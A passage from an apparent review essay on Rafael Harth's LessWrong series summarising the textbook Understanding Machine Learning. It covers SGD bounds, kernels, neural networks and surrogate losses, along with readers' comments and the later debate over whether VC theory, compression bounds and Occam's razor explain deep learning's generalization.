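3. The squared distance is at most B² at the start, because the weights start at zero, and it can't fall below zero. No gradient is longer than ρ. Over T steps, the total excess loss is therefore at most B²/(2η) + ηρ²T/2.
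4. With η = B/(ρ√T), the average excess is at most Bρ/√T, which is no more than ε once T reaches B²ρ²/ε².

Because the loss is convex, the averaged weights do at least as well in expectation as the weights from the individual steps do on average. If you judge papayas by softness alone, ρ² is 2, and B² = 5 is just large enough to allow the Perceptron's rule. You need 10/0.01 = 1,000 papayas to come within 0.1 of the best hinge loss. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features. In the textbook's example of sorting short documents by topic, B²ρ² is below 10,000, although English has more than 100,000 words.

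The bound covers the average result over all possible training sequences, so a particular sequence can give a worse result. Harth's update can also make the weight vector longer than the class allows. The book includes an optional step that moves the vector back to the nearest permitted point without weakening the bound.

Harth skips this proof and works through the one for smooth losses instead, saying the two are quite different, but they share the first two steps and most of the third. The proof for smooth losses replaces the fixed limit ρ² on ‖g_t‖² with 2β times the current loss. It shows that 12B²β/ε² steps are enough, but Harth omits one of the conditions, that the loss is at most 1 when all weights are zero. The proof multiplies the best rule's loss by 1 + ε/3. If that loss is at most 1, this adds no more than ε/3, but if the loss is 100, it adds about 33ε and the promised gap of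 ε no longer follows.

### From support vector machines to clustering

The seventh post, on meta-learning, probably covers testing on held-back data. With 1,000 held-back papayas, you know a finished rule's true error to within about 0.05 at 99% confidence, however complex its class. The eighth covers support vector machines, which choose the separating line farthest from its nearest example, and ways of adding features so that a line can separate more data. (In the last post, Harth describes support vector machines as a case of linear programming, but the book's version minimizes a squared length, so it is a quadratic program.) The ninth covers kernels and boosting. Because m examples span at most m dimensions, kernels let you work with m numbers even if you have added millions of features. Boosting combines many rules that are slightly better than guessing into an accurate one.

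The tenth post introduces neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that each pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a fixed nonlinear function. Harth left the "UML" label out of its title, perhaps to attract readers who weren't following the series. He took one of its ideas from the physicist Max Tegmark and co-authors instead of the textbook: the process that generates the data is often far simpler to describe than the data themselves. A photograph of a cat has millions of pixels, but a few facts about the animal, its pose and the light account for much of the image. This partly answers the no-free-lunch theorem, whose proof gives every possible labelling equal weight. If the world produces mostly simple patterns, a learner that favours them has an advantage.

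Harth probably looked beyond the book here because its neural-network chapter was disappointing. The closing assessment calls it a good example of the book's uninspired chapters. The theory from the fifth and sixth posts also doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in the weights. The bound on the number of SGD steps therefore doesn't apply, even though SGD is the standard way to train them.

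The eleventh post is on nearest-neighbour methods, which label a new papaya based on the labels of the most similar ones you have tried. The twelfth is on dimensionality reduction, which describes examples with fewer features while losing as little information as possible. The thirteenth covers online learning, where you must predict each label before you see it, and clustering, which groups examples that have no labels.

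The last post returns to surrogate losses for problems with more than two labels. In Harth's example, a program gives each picture a score for "dog", "cat" and "no animal" and picks the label with the highest score. Confusing a dog with a cat has a loss of 0.2, and missing an animal has a loss of 1. For each label, the surrogate takes this loss, adds the label's score and subtracts the correct label's score. The largest result is the surrogate loss. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the scores are 0.8 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "no animal". The result is 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.5 for "cat" and 1 + (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.8 for "no animal". The program picks "cat", but the surrogate loss comes from "no animal", which had the lowest score. Harth accepts this as a possible consequence of making the loss convex.

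### What Harth left out

The rest of the last post briefly covers material that Harth had read at least in part. Harth had skipped the chapter on regularization and stability, calling it difficult, and gives only its main idea, which is to minimize the training loss plus a penalty such as λ‖a‖² that favours short weight vectors. Harth rightly describes this as a continuous version of structural risk minimization. The summary therefore lacks the results from which the book derives its guarantee for support vector machines on inseparable data.

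Harth spends a few paragraphs on generative models, which estimate the distribution behind the data instead of only a prediction rule. Harth says more about naive Bayes, a method from the same chapter that simplifies the task by assuming that features are independent within each label. To sort documents into 100 topics with a dictionary of 170,000 words, you then need only about 17 million estimates, one for each pair of word and topic. Harth also warns that two features that are useless separately can determine the label together. For example, if the label is the remainder when you divide f₁ + f₂ by a prime number, and both features are evenly spread, neither feature alone helps you predict it. The book also has a chapter on decision trees, but Harth doesn't list them among the leftovers, and none of the fourteen titles mentions them.

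Harth lists the six chapters of part four but doesn't teach them, because the material was "too difficult for me to cover it at one post per week". The chapters include the proofs of the exact sample sizes in the fundamental theorem, so Harth doesn't prove those in his posts.

### "The best resource on the subject I've seen so far"

That is Harth's overall verdict on the book, but Harth also considers it weaker than other textbooks from MIRI's list. Harth praises part one for starting from the beginning, for its rigour and for its reasonably good explanations. Harth finds parts two and three easier but mixed, with some good chapters and some "quite bad" ones, and suspects that the authors lost inspiration. Harth sees no meaningful distinction between these two parts, although part three, unlike part two, goes beyond PAC learning. Harth admits to being unusually hard to please, and recalls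 immediately getting angry when trying the widely praised textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*.

Harth criticizes the exercises most harshly, finding them lacking throughout. Many seemed to be there so the authors could avoid printing a proof or fit in an extra topic. Harth preferred the exercises in *Topology*, where the early ones check that you understand the definitions and the later ones give you practice with them.

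The chapters that the fifth and sixth posts cover partly support this complaint. Two of the four exercises on SGD are just proofs of results that the chapter states without proof. But the first exercise in the chapter on convex problems is to find a training sequence on which the count of mistakes has a misleading local minimum, which is a good test of whether the reader understands why surrogates are necessary. Even the proof exercises can be useful. One is to prove the bound on smooth losses, and anyone who does so will see where the proof needs the condition missing from Harth's version.

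## Readers' responses and the later debate over the theory

By December 2025, six years after the series began, the first post had 44 points and 12 comments on the sequence's page. The introduction to neural networks had 34 points and 13 comments, and the other twelve posts had between 9 and 25 points. Six of the fourteen posts had no comments, including four in a row, from linear predictors to meta-learning.

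These scores are a poor guide to how many people read the posts or learned from them, because LessWrong gives some members' votes more weight than others' and many readers never vote. Comparing the posts' scores is more informative. The two highest-scoring posts are the easiest to read on their own, so probably more people sampled the series than worked through it.

The commenters did not check the mathematics thoroughly. None of the twelve comments on the first post mentions that Harth's figure of 139 examples is valid only if some rule is perfect. One reader asked whether the true error counts a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. Harth replied that it does, admitted not having thought about it, and edited the post. The difference could matter with papayas, since buying a bad one may annoy you more than passing over a good one.

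A few readers said the posts had helped them, including one who wrote that the first two had cleared up a couple of confusing points. Another, commenting on *Understanding Machine Learning (II)*, had first learned the subject from *Learning From Data*, a textbook by Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin. That book proves the bound on the number of labelings that Harth had stated without proof, but it doesn't cover the no-free-lunch theorem or uniform convergence. Harth's posts made this reader want to read Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook. The reader thought *Learning From Data* would add little for someone already working through that more rigorous book.

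### Traffic, immune systems and video

The longest argument under the first post was about Harth's claim that practically every two-label task is learnable from a fairly small number of examples. A reader called George objected that PAC learning rests on an unstated assumption that there are no spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not in later cases. Harth replied that this is the i.i.d. assumption, which the post states openly. The results are theorems, so they hold whenever the assumption does, though you can dispute whether it is realistic.

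George answered that the assumption fits hardly any system that matters, because the variables in organisms, stock markets and traffic all depend on one another. A tiny change to the immune system, for example, can set off a fatal reaction that no one has observed before. George said the problems that do fit are already solved, held back by a lack of data, or "boring and/or imaginary". Harth didn't try to judge how realistic the assumption is, but added a caveat to the post. Another reader found George's claim much too strong and gave video classification as a counterexample. The frames of one video depend on each other, but you can treat each whole video as a single example and draw the videos independently.

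George mixes up two kinds of dependence. The theory allows the features of a single example to depend on each other in any way, so colour and softness can be closely linked. It requires independence only between separate examples. George's better argument is about missing variables. If taste also depends on rainfall, which you never recorded, a rule you learned in a dry year may fail in a wet one, and sampling more papayas in dry years won't reveal the problem. The video example has the same weakness, since the guarantee no longer holds if people start making different kinds of videos.

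Specialists also disagree about how often the assumption holds. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2025), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes Grünwald's view that it may be "quite realistic in some situations" and cites Shafer as more sceptical. Harth's caveat was therefore the right correction, and George's version is too sweeping.

### Hoogland's attack on empirical risk minimization

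In a later LessWrong post, Jesse Hoogland attacked ERM itself as a foundation for learning theory. Hoogland favours singular learning theory, an alternative that borrows from statistical physics, and made three main complaints:

- Error rates discard information. Two rules that each label half of all papayas correctly have the same true error, even if they disagree about every single papaya.
- ERM hides assumptions about probability. Minimizing squared error, for example, amounts to finding the most likely rule when the observed values are the correct ones plus normally distributed noise, but ERM starts from the loss and never mentions the noise.
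- Theorists combine ERM with uniform convergence, a worst-case guarantee, and the resulting bounds are far too loose for neural networks.

Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on ERM, defended it in a comment. Pathak argued that ERM solves a precisely defined problem, PAC learning, and that any confusion lies in the choice of problem. On this view, someone who only wants predictions doesn't need to model the whole distribution first. Even if papayas of the same colour and softness vary in taste, the best prediction is whichever label is more common among them, so a rule that always gives that answer for them predicts as well as any other. Pathak conceded that neural networks seem to work even where PAC learning provably fails, and that theorists therefore need a better definition of learning.

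Hoogland agreed with all of this and said the original post was outdated and had tried "a little too hard to be provocative", but stood by a companion post on generalization. This partial retraction leaves the complaint about neural networks in place. Pathak shares that complaint and has elsewhere described VC theory as "famously bad at explaining modern ML". The point about opposite rules also still applies if you want to know what a system has learned and not just how often it is right.

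### Networks that can memorize anything

Skalse (2023) explains in *VC Theory Overview*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that the fundamental theorem applies to typical neural networks, because their VC dimension is finite, but that networks often do well with far fewer examples than the theorem requires. If the VC dimension is a million, a gap of 0.1 requires about 100 million examples in the agnostic case, ignoring constant factors. Adding weights also raises the required number, although in practice it usually improves the results.

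Skalse stresses that the theorem is correct as a worst-case result. A network really would need that much data to learn some of the labelings it could represent, but those labelings don't come up in practice. To fix this, Skalse suggests assuming a probability distribution over the possible labelings, so that the guarantee has to cover only the likely ones. Skalse concludes that readers interested in alignment need to understand how systems generalize, and that VC theory doesn't provide this understanding for neural networks.

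Zhang and colleagues had already made the problem hard to ignore with an experiment published in 2016. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes it in detail. The researchers trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, and training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the correct labels. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels.

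A network that has memorized random labels in ten categories has a training error near 0 and a true error of 0.9. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every distribution, including this one, so it must allow a gap of about 0.9 between the two errors. The same bound applies when the network is trained on the same number of correctly labelled photographs, so it can't guarantee a true error much below 0.9, even if the network is nearly always right. Restricting the bound to the part of the class that training reaches doesn't help, because the same training procedure found the memorizing networks.

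Zhang and colleagues also turned off the usual forms of regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, and the networks still did well on new photographs. An explicit trade-off between fit and simplicity, as in SRM, therefore can't fully explain their success.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, teaches the VC results and lists Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David as useful background, but warns that the bounds are often vacuous for large networks, meaning they allow any error rate.

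One commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* objected that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David had already covered two ways around the problem in 2014. One is nonuniform learnability, which Harth explains in the third post. The other is PAC-Bayes, a related approach that bounds the average error of a distribution over rules. Harth only lists it in *UML final*. Both give bounds that depend on the learned rule, so the bound can be tight for a network that has learned a pattern and loose for one that has memorized noise.

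### Measuring the file

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the same objection at length. Wilson published it as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. It accepts that VC dimension can't explain why large networks succeed, but argues that decades-old bounds can, and refers readers to section 7.3 of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. That is the section on minimum description length. Wilson's version of its bound is slightly tighter than the one in Harth's third post. For a rule of k bits, the penalty added to the training error is

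√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

To apply the bound, you train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress the network and use the size of the compressed file as k.

Suppose you have 50,000 training photographs, as in CIFAR-10, and want 95% confidence. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits, and the penalty is about 15, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If you can compress the network to 10,000 bits, the penalty falls to 0.26. So the bound is informative only for extremely compressible networks, but some networks are that compressible. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95% probability, limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10. That limit is informative but loose, since good networks make far fewer mistakes.

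The bound also gives the right result for random labels. Any encoding of 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes at least about 166,000 bits on average, so a network that has memorized them can't have a shorter description. The penalty is then about 1.07, so the bound places no limit on the error rate, which is correct for a rule that is wrong 90% of the time on new examples.

Wilson generally advises allowing a very large class of rules and preferring some of them, rather than excluding the others. In one of Wilson's tests, polynomials of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term did at least as well as ordinary polynomials of degree 2 or 15, whatever the amount of data. This approach is close to what Harth had wanted in the first post. Wilson regards SRM as a narrow version of the idea, because people typically use it to keep the VC dimension down, not to justify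 models of unlimited flexibility.

### Whether simplicity deserves the credit

Wilson describes compressible networks as simple, and Harth had linked minimum description length to Occam's razor. Sterkenburg rejects that link because the length of a description depends on the language, but argues that structural risk minimization (SRM) does justify a preference for simplicity. This is the simplicity of a class of rules rather than a single rule, measured by the VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how the rules are described.

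Sterkenburg uses a comparison to answer the objection that SRM helps only if the truth happens to be simple, which would make any argument for it circular. The comparison involves 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. You can run ERM on the largest class or use SRM with equal weights. If the best rule is already in the 25th class, the bound on your estimation error is a little over half as large with SRM as with ERM. If the best rule first appears in the 100th class, the bound is about 2% larger with SRM. So SRM can help a lot and do very little harm, even if you have no idea whether the truth is simple.

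You can also tell roughly how the bet has turned out. If SRM picks a rule from an early class and its training error is low, you have reason to trust it. If the training error is high, or the rule comes from a late class, you have reason to reconsider your choice of classes. This answers the charge of circularity well, but, as Sterkenburg acknowledges, it doesn't tell you how to order the classes. The paper also leaves open whether the argument still matters for networks that succeed with huge classes and no explicit penalty.

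Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) take up that question in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, basing much of their account on Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook. In their view, recent explanations of deep learning have changed the meaning of "simple". The word describes classes of models in the classical theorems, but in the new explanations it describes the individual models that training selects. They know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity with its success on new data, so they think using the same word obscures an unproved assumption.

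Wilson's bound is not such a theorem, because it holds for any description language you choose in advance, including one that gives short descriptions to rules no one would call simple. Wilson is right that it guarantees a particular network will do well if it has a low training error and compresses to a small file under a scheme you fixed beforehand. But the bound doesn't explain why training produces such networks, or why short descriptions fit real photographs so well, and the criticism by Sterkenburg and colleagues is sound on this point.

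The first of these questions has some partial answers. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew a network's weights at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks did about as well on new data as ones trained with SGD. This suggests that most settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so SGD doesn't need a special bias toward the ones that do. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible settings computes functions that much narrower networks can also compute.

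Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, found a way to estimate a network's description length without compressing the network. The method can be pictured as one person sending the training labels to another, who already has the photographs and an identical untrained network. The labels go in batches, and after each batch both people train their networks on everything sent so far. The better the network predicts the next batch, the fewer bits are needed to send it. The measure is the total number of bits minus the number needed if both had started with the fully trained network. It is low if the network learns the pattern early. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, its correlations with the gap between training and test performance were at least 0.9.

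That is strong evidence that compression and success on new data are correlated, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other. Yang and colleagues say it is debated whether Occam-style reasoning works for large networks. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead gives bounds that depend on the features a trained network has learned. These bounds are tight when a few directions account for most of the variation in those features.
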